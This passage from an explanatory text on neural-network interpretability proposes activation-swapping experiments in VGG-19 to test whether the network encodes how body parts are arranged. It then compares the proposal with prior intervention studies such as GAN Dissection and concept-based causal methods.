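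A better approach is to replace vectors with real ones at the end of VGG-19's fourth block and measure the effects in the deepest convolutional layer and the output. ImageNet labels that involve people, such as "ballplayer" and "scuba diver", would be suitable outputs. The two accounts make different predictions:

| Change in the earlier layer | If the network combines parts and their arrangement | If it only registers which parts are present |
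|---|---|---|
| Replace arms with another person's arms in the same pose | Little change | Little change |
| Replace arms with legs | "Limb" stays the same; "body" and the output change | "Limb" stays the same; the output changes with the evidence from each part |
| Exchange arms and legs | "Body" and the output change | Little change |
| Remove the arms, with and without a visible torso | The effect depends on the torso | The effect is the same both times |

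Exchanging arms and legs is the most informative test, because it keeps the same parts and changes only their arrangement. It needs a control, since moving vectors also creates unnatural seams and puts position signals in the wrong place. Exchanging the left and right arms would have similar side effects but leave an ordinary body. If exchanging arms and legs changes the output much more than this control does, arrangement probably matters. "Body" would also have to change at positions well away from the altered ones, such as the waist, because overlap alone will change neighbouring vectors.

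As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done this with body parts in a CNN classifier. Existing interventions mostly measure the output. Bau and colleagues switched off channels for snow and mountains in a scene classifier, and Sharma switched off aircraft features. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) comes closer to DFF. It changes the NMF coefficients for a concept, rebuilds the activations and measures the effect on the choice between two classes, such as beagle and English foxhound, but not the effect on other concepts. Its main comparison covers 202 pairs of classes.

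*Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations* (2018) trained autoencoders at several layers of a network, treated their features as concepts, and built a causal model that linked the concepts to one another and to the output. Its causal queries ranked concepts by their effect on the output. In one example, the most influential concept had an effect of 0.13 on the classification. The same method could instead estimate how an arm concept affects a body concept in a later layer.

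The closest example of tracing a part through later layers is in a convolutional network that generates pictures. *GAN Dissection* (2018) set the channels for "door" to the same high values at different positions in pictures of churches, then measured the changes in every later layer. The effect depended on the position, and only some interventions produced a visible change. A part-whole account predicts a similar dependence on surroundings for arms. But a generator has to put doors in plausible places to make a convincing picture, while BagNets show that an image classifier can do well without that constraint.
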